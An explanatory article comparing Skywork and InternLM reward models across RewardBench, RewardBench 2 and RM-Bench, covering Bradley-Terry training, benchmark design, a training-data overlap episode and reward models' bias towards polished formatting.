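# Whether Chinese open reward models keep their rank on newer benchmarks

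## Reward models, the first RewardBench and its Chinese leaders

A reward model is a language model adapted to return a number instead of text. Given a prompt and an answer, it returns a score, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers use these scores mostly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. Developers also use the scores to filter training data and to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, which is called best-of-N. The reward model's flaws carry over into all of these uses. For example, if it gives long answers too much credit, a language model trained on its scores will tend to write long answers.

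In March 2024 the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, released RewardBench, the first public benchmark and leaderboard for reward models. By October the Chinese company Skywork AI held first place with a model that anyone can download. Reward models from Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternLM family also scored well. Researchers have since built harder tests, including RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench. The Chinese models' ranks on those tests could indicate whether the first ranking measured good judgement of answers in general or skill at one particular set of questions.

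### How a reward model learns to score

Developers train a reward model on a large set of preference pairs. Each pair has one prompt and two answers, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or another AI model. The developer takes an existing language model, called the backbone, and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. Training then adjusts the whole model so that it scores the chosen answer in each pair higher than the rejected one.

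Most open reward models do this with a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, set it out, the probability that answer A beats answer B depends only on the two scores r(A) and r(B):

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen answer. If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the gap is 1, the formula gives a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so the pair changes the model's parameters much more. If the chosen answer leads by 4, the loss is only 0.02 and the pair barely changes the parameters.

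Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the training loss and the predicted probability that one answer is preferred. Adding 10 to both scores changes neither, so a score of 12 from one reward model cannot be compared with a score of 2 from another. Benchmarks therefore compare reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. This measure ignores the size of the difference, and random guessing gives 50%.

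### What RewardBench contains

RewardBench has 2,985 test pairs in four sections. Chat (358 pairs) pairs a good answer with a plainly weaker one, for instance GPT-4 Turbo's with that of Alpaca 7B, a small early chatbot. Chat Hard (456 pairs) comes mostly from LLMBar, a collection designed to fool language models acting as judges, in which the rejected answer reads well but answers a slightly different question. In Safety (740 pairs), the right choice is usually a refusal of a dangerous or offensive request, but in 250 of the pairs the question is harmless, though it contains an alarming word, and the right choice is to answer it. Reasoning (1,431 pairs) pairs correct code with buggy code, often only one or two tokens different, and correct mathematics with faulty mathematics.

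The score is an average over sections, so a pair in a small section weighs more than a pair in a large one. Lambert and colleagues also included a fifth section, at half weight, made of older test sets. Skywork's papers leave it out, so some published scores for the same model differ slightly. ArmoRM, an American reward model, scores 89.0 with the fifth section and 90.8 without it.

The benchmark's design largely explains why the top scores soon clustered above 90. Some of the material was easy from the start. Of the 20 best open models that Lambert and colleagues listed, 18 scored above 90 on Chat, while the best score on Chat Hard was 76.8. Each prompt also had only two answers, so guessing alone would score about 50. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) moved to four answers, partly to widen the range between guessing and strong models' scores. It also used newly collected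 prompts, since the older benchmark had taken its prompts from public test sets already in wide use.

By mid-2024, Chat Hard was the only section where developers could still gain much on the leaderboard. Skywork's best model beat ArmoRM by 3.0 points overall. Its entire lead came from the 456 pairs in Chat Hard, where it was 14.6 points ahead, and it was slightly behind on each of the other three sections.

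The top scores are so close together that exact ranks are also unreliable. If the pairs are treated as a random sample, a score near 94 has a standard error of about half a point. Testing two models on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but a lead of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one model is better.

### The first-generation models

InternLM's reward models come in three sizes, with 1.8, 7 and 20 billion parameters. Each starts from InternLM's own chat model, so the underlying models are Chinese too. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), InternLM trained them on 2.4 million preference pairs covering dialogue, writing, summarisation, code and mathematics. InternLM describes the pairs as partly human-annotated and partly AI-made, and has not released them.

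InternLM's training recipe differs slightly from plain Bradley-Terry in that it multiplies the loss by a factor that shrinks it for pairs the model already ranks correctly, so that easy pairs don't dominate training. In the example above, the correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 would contribute a loss of about 0.09 instead of 0.31, while the wrongly ordered pair would keep its full 1.31. A second loss term keeps all scores between −5 and 5. The reward model also receives a different instruction for each kind of task, so it can apply different standards to poetry and code, for example. The largest of the three models scores 90.2 on RewardBench, with 98.9 on Chat but only 76.5 on Chat Hard.

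Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, took almost the opposite approach. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) made two reward models by fine-tuning the instruction-tuned versions of two American models, Google's Gemma 2 27B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and collected no preferences of their own. They used a plain Bradley-Terry loss, and none of the seven alternatives they tried on the 27B model, including a version of InternLM's, did better overall.

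Skywork's contribution was its choice of data. The team started from about 378,000 public pairs and kept 81,973. Roughly 7,200 come from HelpSteer2, an Nvidia dataset with human ratings. Another 8,500 come from OffsetBias, in which the rejected answers look well formed but contain planted errors, and 6,700 deal with safety. The remaining 59,500, nearly three quarters of the total, come from the Magpie collections, in which Meta's Llama models generated both the questions and the answers, and ArmoRM's scores determined which answer counted as better. Half of the Magpie pairs Skywork kept are mathematics problems.

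This selection raised scores on RewardBench. Trained on a popular mixture of 700,000 pairs, the Llama backbone scored 86.9. With Skywork's unfiltered 378,000 pairs it reached 91.8, and with the final 82,000 it reached 92.5. The Gemma model went from 88.1 to 92.6 to 93.8 over the same three steps and took first place. Most of the gain was again on Chat Hard, where the Llama model rose from 67.3 to 87.3. Data like OffsetBias plausibly helped there, because that section contains polished but wrong answers. A RewardBench score cannot show whether the skill carries over to other tests.

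After the release, Liu and colleagues filtered the data further and added back some pairs they had earlier thrown out, which raised the two models' RewardBench scores to 96.8 and 95.5. They did not release these versions, partly because they could not tell whether the gains reflected overfitting or a better training signal. The gains show how much a team could raise its score by reselecting public data, without changing the backbone or method.

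### The overlap with the test

While Skywork was writing its paper, the RewardBench team found that part of Skywork's training data overlapped with the benchmark. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) credits the discovery to Nathan Lambert, RewardBench's first author. A script that searched for shared runs of about seven words or more flagged 5,402 prompts in Skywork's data, which matched 673 prompts in RewardBench. Nearly all of the flagged prompts were in one Magpie collection.

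The overlap probably arose indirectly, through Magpie data, which is made by giving a language model only the opening of a user's turn and having it generate the question. The RewardBench team suspected that Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B on some of the prompts that later went into the benchmark, and that the model then reproduced them. The same script also flagged 15,349 prompts in the 700,000-pair mixture, which other teams had used for several high-ranking models.

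Skywork removed the flagged Magpie pairs, named the cleaned dataset v0.2 (the original became v0.1) and retrained both models on the remaining 77,000. Their scores rose slightly, from 93.8 to 94.3 for the 27B model and from 92.5 to 93.1 for the 8B. They should have dropped if the overlap had been inflating them.

That is decent evidence that the overlap had not put Skywork on top. The overlap was in the prompts, and Llama had written new answers to them, so the reward model had not trained on the test pairs themselves. But the cleaning only cut the flagged training prompts to 445, and 460 RewardBench prompts still had a match somewhere in the data, although Liu and colleagues got virtually the same scores after training on a version with every match removed. The retraining also used a small validation set to decide when to stop, so the data may not have been the only thing that changed. The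 27B model lost 1.5 points on Chat Hard, as expected if contamination had inflated its earlier score, but that is about seven pairs, and the 8B model gained 1.1 points on the same section.

Liu and colleagues guessed that the deleted pairs had expressed preferences at odds with those in RewardBench. If so, the cleaning brought the training data closer to the benchmark's preferences. Even with no test items in its training set, a team can raise its score by choosing data that suits the test. Wang, HelpSteer2's first author, takes the episode as a sign that Skywork knew how to select data for a popular leaderboard, though he adds that intention is hard to establish.

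### Sixteen of the top twenty

Because Skywork published both its models and its data, other teams built on them. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or were trained on closely similar data. They took this as a sign that open reward models had stagnated since September 2024.

The finding means that Skywork has more influence than its own two places on the leaderboard suggest, since models such as INF-ORM and QRM draw heavily on its work. It also means that the top 20 models on RewardBench were not all developed independently. If the shared data suited RewardBench unusually well, most of the leaders would share a weakness that RewardBench is poorly suited to detect.

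### The 24-model comparison

To follow a model from one benchmark to the next, one needs scores for the same models on all of them. The fullest set comes from the same 2025 paper, in which Skywork AI introduced V2, its second generation of reward models. It covers 24 earlier Bradley-Terry reward models on seven benchmarks, the original RewardBench among them. Fourteen of the 24 score above 90 on RewardBench, all within five points of one another. The first-generation models start from these positions:

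| Model | Backbone | Training pairs | RewardBench score | Place among the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 77,000, public | 94.3 | 4 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | Gemma 2 27B (Google) | 82,000, public | 93.8 | 6 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 77,000, public | 93.1 | 7 (tied) |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 82,000, public | 92.5 | 11 |
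| InternLM2-Reward 20B | InternLM2 20B | 2.4 million, private | 90.2 | 14 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | InternLM2 7B | 2.4 million, private | 87.6 | 17 |
| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | InternLM2 1.8B | 2.4 million, private | 82.0 | 22 |

The three models above Skywork's best are INF-ORM (95.1), LDL-Reward (95.0) and QRM-Gemma (94.4). Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B is fifth, with 93.9.

The comparison has an obvious weakness because Skywork made it while presenting a new product and had reason to want the older models, including its own, to look poor. It also covers only 24 of the 166 models then on the leaderboard, and several of the 24 are closely related.

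The paper is also internally inconsistent. Three of the 24 models appear again in an appendix as baselines for another experiment, with some different scores. GRM-gemma2-2B, a small model, has 88.5 on RewardBench in the main comparison and 80.5 in the appendix. That could be a one-digit typo, but the model's other scores differ too, such as on JudgeBench, where it has 63.5 in one place and 69.4 in the other. BTRM-Qwen2-7B's two scores on RMB, a benchmark of everyday tasks, differ by 8.7 points. INF-ORM changes only on RM-Bench, from 75.4 to 73.8. Liu and colleagues don't explain the differences. The changes go in both directions, so they look more like carelessness or different test settings than deliberate skewing.

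Outside checks are more reassuring. The comparison's RewardBench 2 scores match to the decimal those that Malik and colleagues published for three of the four first-generation Skywork models. Their list of leaders omits the fourth, the 8B v0.2. The comparison also matches their scores for four models by other teams: INF-ORM, QRM-Gemma, URM and LDL-Reward.

The section scores that Lambert and colleagues printed for the original RewardBench allow a similar check on older models. They give 84.7 for FsfairX, the same as Skywork's figure, 79.8 for RM-Mistral, compared with Skywork's 80.9, and 82.7 for Starling-34B, compared with Skywork's 80.8.

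Differences of one or two points between models in this comparison are therefore best ignored, as are any changes of rank that depend on them. For the smaller models, on benchmarks other than RewardBench 2, even a five-point gap needs support from a second source. But errors of the size found here would seldom, on their own, move a model from the top five to the bottom five.

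## RewardBench 2: choosing the best of four answers

The Allen Institute for AI, which built the original RewardBench, released RewardBench 2 in June 2025, fifteen months after the first version. Of the newer tests, it is the most similar to the original, whose leaderboard Skywork led. Three of its six domains are harder successors to sections of the first RewardBench, and the score still mostly measures how often a reward model prefers the right answer. Skywork's first-generation models roughly kept their places on it, while InternLM's largest model fell from 14th to 21st among the 24 models in Skywork's comparison.

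### How the institute built the test

The first RewardBench reused public prompts. To avoid this, Malik and colleagues took about 70% of RewardBench 2's 1,865 prompts from real conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot logs that users had agreed to share, and used only unpublished ones. They also compared their prompts with twenty widely used language model evaluations and found no overlap. The remaining prompts cover Safety and Ties. The Safety prompts come from an existing collection on when a chatbot should refuse, and the team wrote the Ties prompts.

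Outside the Ties domain, each prompt has four answers, and only one is right. The reward model scores all four and succeeds only if the right answer gets the highest score, so random guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer right or wrong | How the team checked the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Wrong answers contain factual errors, some natural and some planted | Two language models had to agree |
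| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | The right answer obeys an exact rule, such as "Answer without the letter u" | Programs tested the rule |
| Math | 183 | The right answer reaches the correct result | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | The right answer handles a doubtful request properly, usually by declining some or all of it | Written criteria and human checks |
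| Focus | 495 | Wrong answers respond to a slightly altered version of the prompt | The team checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Several answers are right | By hand |

Some labels are more reliable than others. A program can check with certainty whether an answer contains the letter u. The Factuality labels depend on GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two models disagreed, but any mistake that both models made is still in the test.

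In Precise Instruction Following, all four answers to a prompt come from the same language model. If they came from different models, a reward model might have to choose between a clumsy answer that follows the instruction and an excellent one that breaks it, and it is not obvious which is better.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model. To limit this bias, they collected answers from 20 models. None of these is a Gemma or InternLM model, so the bias should have little effect on the scores of Skywork's Gemma-based 27B models or any of InternLM's.

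### How the scoring works

The final score is the plain average of the six domain scores. Ties has 102 prompts and Focus has 495, so one Ties prompt affects the final score almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. The small domains also make the final score less precise than an average over all 1,865 prompts would be. For a model that scores about 76, the standard error is roughly 1.1 points.

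Ties has its own scoring rule because its questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", have several correct answers. Part of the score depends on whether every right answer outscores every wrong one. The rest depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones.

Suppose a reward model gives the right answers red, green and violet scores of 3.0, 2.8 and 2.5, and gives the wrong answer, brown, 1.0. It passes both parts because even violet leads brown by 1.5, while the right answers differ by at most 0.5. If violet scored 1.2 instead, every right answer would still outscore brown, but violet would lead brown by only 0.2 and trail red by 1.8. A language model trained on those scores would gain nine times as much from switching from violet to red as from switching from brown to violet, so it would mostly learn to say red.

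### How the first generation scored

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Drop | Place among the 24, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | 93.8 | 75.8 | 18.0 | 6 → 4 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 19.0 | 4 → 5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | 92.5 | 73.1 | 19.4 | 11 → 7 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 21.3 | 7 (tied) → 9 |
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 90.2 | 56.3 | 33.9 | 14 → 21 |
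| InternLM2-Reward 7B | 87.6 | 53.4 | 34.2 | 17 → 22 |
| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | 82.0 | 39.0 | 43.0 | 22 → 24 |

All 24 models scored lower on the new test, by 24 points on average. All four Skywork models dropped less than average, and all three InternLM models dropped much more.

Three of the 24 models scored higher than Skywork's best. QRM-Gemma and Nemotron-70B each scored 76.7, and INF-ORM scored 76.5. Those leads are smaller than the standard error, and both QRM-Gemma and INF-ORM build on Skywork's work. Skywork's cleaned v0.2 models were slightly ahead of v0.1 on the first test and are slightly behind on this one, but the differences are too small to mean much.

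Malik and colleagues' own list of leaders also includes large general-purpose models used as judges. Skywork's newer V2 heads the list. Skywork's 27B v0.1 ranks between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (76.5) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (75.4).

Skywork's 27B v0.1 scores 94.2 on Safety, 93.2 on Focus and 82.6 on Ties, but 73.7 on Factuality, 70.5 on Math and only 40.3 on Precise Instruction Following. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro does better on Math (89.8) and Precise Instruction Following (61.9) but worse on Focus (80.5). Focus succeeds Chat Hard, the section that had put Skywork ahead on the first RewardBench, so Skywork's skill at spotting polished answers to the wrong question carried over to new prompts.

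The final version of the paper, published at ICLR 2026, left the first-generation Skywork scores unchanged. One ICLR page calls the work *RewardEval*, with an otherwise identical abstract, but Malik and colleagues' proceedings entry keeps the name RewardBench 2.

### How much of the drop is arithmetic

The fall from 93.8 to 75.8 overstates the decline because the two scores are on different scales. The first RewardBench required a reward model to score the right answer above one wrong answer, while RewardBench 2 requires it to score the right answer above three. If the model wins each comparison with probability p, and the three results are independent, it picks the right answer with probability p³. A model with 93.8% pairwise accuracy would then score 0.938³, or 82.5%, on best-of-four questions no harder than the old ones.

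Taking the cube root of a best-of-four score converts it back into pairwise accuracy. Skywork's 27B v0.1 scored 75.8%, which corresponds to about 91.2% on pairs, so on that scale it lost 2.6 points instead of 18. InternLM's 20B model scored 56.3%, which corresponds to about 82.6%, a loss of 7.6 points instead of 34. The format thus explains most of both drops, but the remaining loss is about three times as large for InternLM as for Skywork.

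The three comparisons are not independent, because each one involves the same right answer. If that answer is short and plain, and the reward model favours long ones, it may well lose to all three rivals. Three independent coin tosses all come up heads 12.5% of the time, but a model that scores answers at random puts the right answer first 25% of the time, because the comparisons share that answer.

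Since a model that wins one comparison on a prompt tends to win the others, its pairwise accuracy is probably somewhat lower than the cube root suggests. Even without assuming independence, we can set limits, because a model wins all three comparisons on each prompt it gets right and at most two on each prompt it gets wrong. A score of 75.8% therefore means a pairwise accuracy between 75.8% and 91.9%, and 56.3% means one between 56.3% and 85.4%. Both upper limits are below the models' scores on the first RewardBench, so the new questions are harder for both models, whatever the effect of the format.

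This conversion does not work for the Ties domain, because its questions have more than one right answer and it partly measures gaps between scores. Converting the other five domains separately gives Skywork's 27B v0.1 an average of 89.8% on pairs. That is slightly lower than the quick calculation gives, but still a loss of only four points.

### Where InternLM lost its points

Malik and colleagues print domain scores only for the leading models, and Liu and colleagues do much the same, so neither paper breaks down InternLM's total. Focus seems the most likely weak domain, because Chat Hard was already the weak section for InternLM's 20B model, at 76.5. InternLM's model card lists Chat Hard scores of 66.7 for the 7B model and 58.1 for the 1.8B, while *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists 91.4 for Skywork's 27B v0.1.

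But Focus is only one of six domains and cannot explain the whole fall. InternLM's 20B model averages 19.5 points less than Skywork's, or about 117 points less in total across the six domains. Even if InternLM's model had done no better than guessing on Focus, that would account for only 68 of those points, and almost 50 would have to come from other domains. ArmoRM's scores also count against the Focus explanation. Its Chat Hard score, 76.8, was practically the same as that of InternLM's 20B model, but its RewardBench 2 score, 66.5, is ten points higher.

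The backbone probably matters more. Seven of the 24 models are built on something other than Meta's Llama 3 family or Google's Gemma 2, and all seven finished in the bottom eight. They include the three InternLM models and others built on Mistral, Yi and Qwen2. This is only suggestive, because these models mostly have older training data as well as older backbones, and most of them were already near the bottom of the first RewardBench. The main exception was InternLM's 20B model, which fell into the bottom eight on the new test.

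InternLM's scores here come from Skywork's comparison, but the fall is unlikely to be a measurement error. The comparison's RewardBench 2 scores matched the institute's wherever they could be checked, and a single faulty run would not explain why all three sizes of InternLM fell by similar or larger amounts.

### What Skywork's training data contributes

Released reward models differ in backbone, data and settings at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these produced a high score. Malik and colleagues, who suspected that some developers had fitted their models to the first RewardBench, trained about 120 reward models of their own under controlled conditions. They used Skywork's set of about 80,000 preference pairs and the institute's own set of about 270,000. The institute had used GPT-4o as the judge when making its set for Tulu 3, a family of language models built on Llama 3.1.

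| Backbone | Training data | Overall | Factuality | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 63.5 | 74.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 |
| | Skywork | 66.7 | 62.9 | 88.0 | 93.7 |
| | Both | 68.2 | 73.3 | 89.8 | 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 86.7 | 76.2 |
| | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 89.6 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 63.7 | 69.1 | 78.4 | 76.0 |
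| | Skywork | 64.5 | 60.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 |
| | Both | 73.3 | 74.7 | 79.8 | 81.4 |

Skywork's data gave higher scores than the Tulu data on Focus and Safety but lower scores on Factuality. Two more Tulu backbones, from later stages of training, showed the same pattern. Across all five backbones, Skywork's data gave scores 7 to 22 points higher on Focus and 9 to 13 points lower on Factuality. Its overall lead was at most four points, and on the Llama and Qwen backbones it was about one point, which is within the noise. Still, Skywork's data matched or beat a set more than three times its size. Training on both sets gave the best overall score every time.

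For each combination, the team tried different settings, and the row shows the model that scored highest on this same benchmark. This selection inflates all the figures a little, but it is unlikely to have produced a 22-point difference on Focus.

The backbone matters as much as the data. Two reward models were trained on both sets of pairs and were meant to differ only in their backbone. The one built on the raw Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9, while the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Qwen-based models were the best at mathematics. The 7B Qwen model trained on Skywork's data scored 71.6 on Math, more than either of the institute's 70B reward models. Gaps this large make it plausible that an older backbone lowered InternLM's score substantially.

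### Does a high score predict a useful reward model?

Malik and colleagues tested this first with best-of-N selection. They used Tulu 3 8B SFT to generate 16 answers to each question in seven common evaluations, covering areas including mathematics, code, factual knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models picked the answer it scored highest for each question, and the team marked those picks as if they were the language model's only answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the results.

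The correlation is strong, but the 113 models ranged from very poor to very good, and it could well be weaker among the leaders alone. The team also deliberately chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the reward models had little to choose between. Factuality scores predicted the results best. Focus, where Skywork's models are strongest, was among the weaker predictors, perhaps because none of the seven evaluations tests that skill directly.

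In the second test, the team used reinforcement learning to train Tulu 3 8B SFT separately with each of 17 reward models. They used the standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and measured each trained model on nine tasks. Tulu 3 8B SFT averaged 54.1 on those tasks before this training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
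|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu backbone, Tulu data or both sets | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu backbone, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct backbone | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu backbone, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at picking answers, but they worked poorly for training. The model trained with the top scorer finished at 54.5, barely above where it started. The nine reward models in the first row all produced training results of about 60, although their benchmark scores differed by 19 points. A reward model that scored only 42.0 on the benchmark, but shared the trained model's lineage, worked as well for training as the best of the Llama group.

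So a mismatch of lineage lowered scores after training by four or five points, while a higher benchmark score brought no further improvement once a reward model was reasonably good. The mismatch was not large, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model. The team repeated the Llama runs with a weaker penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the gap remained. But the evidence comes from one trained model and one algorithm, with only three reward models in the mismatched group.

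Two of the reward models provide a fairly clean test of Skywork's data. They shared the Tulu backbone, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but one was trained on Skywork's pairs and the other on Tulu's. The Skywork-trained model scored 65.6 on RewardBench 2, against 60.0 for the other, but did worse in both practical tests, by 4.4 points in best-of-16 selection and 1.0 point in reinforcement learning. The comparison somewhat favours the Tulu data, because that data includes answers from the language model the team was testing, and the reinforcement learning used its prompts.

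Malik and colleagues also tested the same pair on other benchmarks. The Skywork-trained model led by 8.3 points on the first RewardBench but trailed by 0.8 points on RM-Bench and by 2.5 and 1.3 points on the two parts of PPE. Skywork's data therefore gave the largest advantage on the benchmark Skywork had used to choose it, a smaller one on that benchmark's successor, and none on tests of a different design. The final version of the paper gives two RewardBench 2 scores for several of the 17 models, but they never differ by more than 0.6 points.

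Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own backbone instead of downloading the model itself. Developers can follow this advice with Skywork's first generation because its training pairs are public. Because InternLM's training pairs are not public, other teams can use its finished reward models but cannot retrain them on their own backbone.

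## RM-Bench: content against style

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model still picks the right answer when the wrong one is longer and better formatted. In the 24-model comparison, Skywork's best-known model, the 27B v0.2, falls from 4th on the first RewardBench to 17th on RM-Bench, while InternLM's, the 20B, rises from 14th to 5th. On RewardBench 2, by contrast, Skywork's first-generation models stayed near the top and InternLM's fell towards the bottom.

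### How the test separates content from style

In the first RewardBench, the better answer often came from a stronger language model, so a reward model could score well by recognising that model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) avoided this by taking the right and wrong answers from the same model, GPT-4o, for every prompt except the dangerous requests, which make up about a fifth of the test. For chat prompts, they had GPT-4o add a factual error to a correct answer, and people checked both versions. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers to each problem and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. One code task requires a program that rounds 14.5 to 15, and the wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which returns 14. For safety prompts, the wrong answer either refuses a harmless request or complies with a dangerous one. An uncensored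 Llama model wrote the dangerous answers.

Each answer then exists in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown, the markup for headings, bold type and lists. GPT-4o removed the markup to make a plain detailed version, and summarised that to make a short one. Each prompt thus has three right answers and three wrong ones, which give nine comparisons:

| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed, Markdown |
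|---|---|---|---|
| **Right: short** | normal | hard | hard |
| **Right: detailed** | easy | normal | hard |
| **Right: detailed, Markdown** | easy | easy | normal |

The easy, normal and hard scores are the accuracies over the cells with those labels, and the overall score is the average of the three.

One chat prompt asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. The short right answer describes a thought experiment about quantum superposition. The short wrong answer replaces "superposition" with "entanglement" and is otherwise identical. Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 points for the correct physics and a full point for each step up in presentation. The right answer then scores 1.2, 2.2 and 3.2 in the three styles, and the wrong one scores 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. The right answer scores higher by 0.2 in every normal comparison and by more in every easy one. It scores lower in every hard comparison,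 such as the short right answer (1.2) against the detailed wrong one (2.0). The reward model's accuracy is therefore 100% on easy and normal comparisons and 0% on hard ones, for an average of 67%.

Real scores can look like this. A reward model called URM gave a short correct description of the cat 4.48 and the wrong version 4.47. Adding a clause to the end of the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

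The styles are imperfectly matched. In chat, the detailed wrong answers are about 16% longer than the detailed right ones, so even the normal comparisons slightly penalise a reward model that favours length.

### The reversal

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Place among the 24, RewardBench → RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-Reward 20B | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 | 72.1 | 14 → 5 |
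| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.1 | not given | not given | not given | 71.8 | 11 → 7 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.1 | not given | not given | not given | 68.5 | 6 → 16 |
| Skywork-Reward 27B v0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 | 67.6 | 4 → 17 |
| InternLM2-Reward 7B | not given | not given | not given | 67.1 | 17 → 18 (tied) |
| InternLM2-Reward 1.8B | not given | not given | not given | 66.2 | 22 → 21 (tied) |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 | 64.7 | 7 (tied) → 24 |

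Liu and colleagues at Skywork reported scores by difficulty for nine older models. Skywork's 27B v0.2 scores lowest of the nine on the hard comparisons, and InternLM's 20B scores highest. The two models are only 2.3 points apart when the responses being compared have the same style.

Random guessing would score about 50 on the hard comparisons. The 27B v0.2 scores 42.1, and with a standard error of at most 1.4 points, that gap is too large to be chance. The model can often detect the errors, since it picks the right answer in 72% of the normal comparisons. In many hard pairs, then, better presentation must raise the wrong answer's score by more than the error lowers it. The top scorer in Skywork's later V2 series reaches 93.5 on the hard comparisons, so a low score is avoidable.

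A rough estimate of the size of the effect comes from treating the score gap in each pair as a fixed bonus for correctness, plus or minus a fixed bonus for presentation, plus random variation that follows a bell curve. The normal and hard scores then imply that presentation counts about a third more than correctness for Skywork's 27B v0.2, and about half as much as correctness for InternLM's 20B. The same assumptions predict easy scores of 91 and 83, reasonably close to the actual 88.9 and 79.4.

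The overall average largely hides this, because a model that favours good presentation gains points on the easy comparisons and loses them on the hard ones. The 27B v0.2 scores 17 points above its normal score on easy and 30 below it on hard, so its average is only about four points below normal. In Liu, Yao and colleagues' table, BTRM-Qwen2-7B and SOLAR 10.7B have almost the same average, 64.9 and 64.8, but hard scores of 34.5 and 69.4. SOLAR scores only 57.5 on easy, which suggests a bias towards plain answers, so a high hard score alone does not prove good judgement either.

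Two later experiments support the view that presentation causes the errors. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched six reward models, including Skywork's 8B v0.1, for internal features that respond to Markdown. Suppressing ten such features in each model raised hard accuracy by 7.3 points on average and left overall accuracy about the same.

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained Gemma 2 9B on Skywork's v0.2 pairs, then trained it again after changing how much each pair counted and swapping the labels of about 5% of them. The hard score rose from 42.4 to 56.6 and the easy score fell from 87.6 to 73.6, while the average barely changed, from 66.9 to 66.4. They chose the pair weights using RM-Bench, so the gain is weak evidence of improvement on other tests. Their analysis also suggests a source of the style bias. Pairs from Magpie Ultra, one of the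 Magpie collections in Skywork's data, helped more on easy comparisons than on hard ones, while the OffsetBias pairs tended to reduce the bias.

### Where InternLM's lead comes from

The RM-Bench paper's own table has a different order. Skywork's 8B v0.1 is first of 36 models with 70.1, and InternLM's 20B is fifth with 68.3. The table does not include Skywork's two 27B models or any v0.2 model. Eleven models appear in both this table and Skywork's comparison, and ten of them score 1.7 to 4.5 points higher in Skywork's.

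The main reason seems to be weighting. Liu, Yao and colleagues give the four domains equal weight. Skywork's comparison appears to give every prompt equal weight, which raises the share of mathematics from 25% to 40%. Reweighting the original domain scores by number of prompts gives 80.3, 74.4 and 62.3 on the three levels for InternLM's 20B model, very close to Skywork's figures.

The chat percentages in the RM-Bench paper fit a set of 183 prompts, but the paper's table of counts lists 129 chat prompts. *AdaJudge* (2026) gives a total of about 1,330 prompts for the whole benchmark, which is consistent with the smaller count.

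The weighting matters because InternLM's strength on hard comparisons is so uneven:

| Hard accuracy | Prompts | Skywork 8B v0.1 | InternLM2 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Mathematics | 529 | 28.4 | 67.4 |
| Code | 228 | 30.7 | 37.1 |
| Safety, should answer | 157 | 89.6 | 53.5 |
| Safety, should refuse | 284 | 97.2 | 95.4 |
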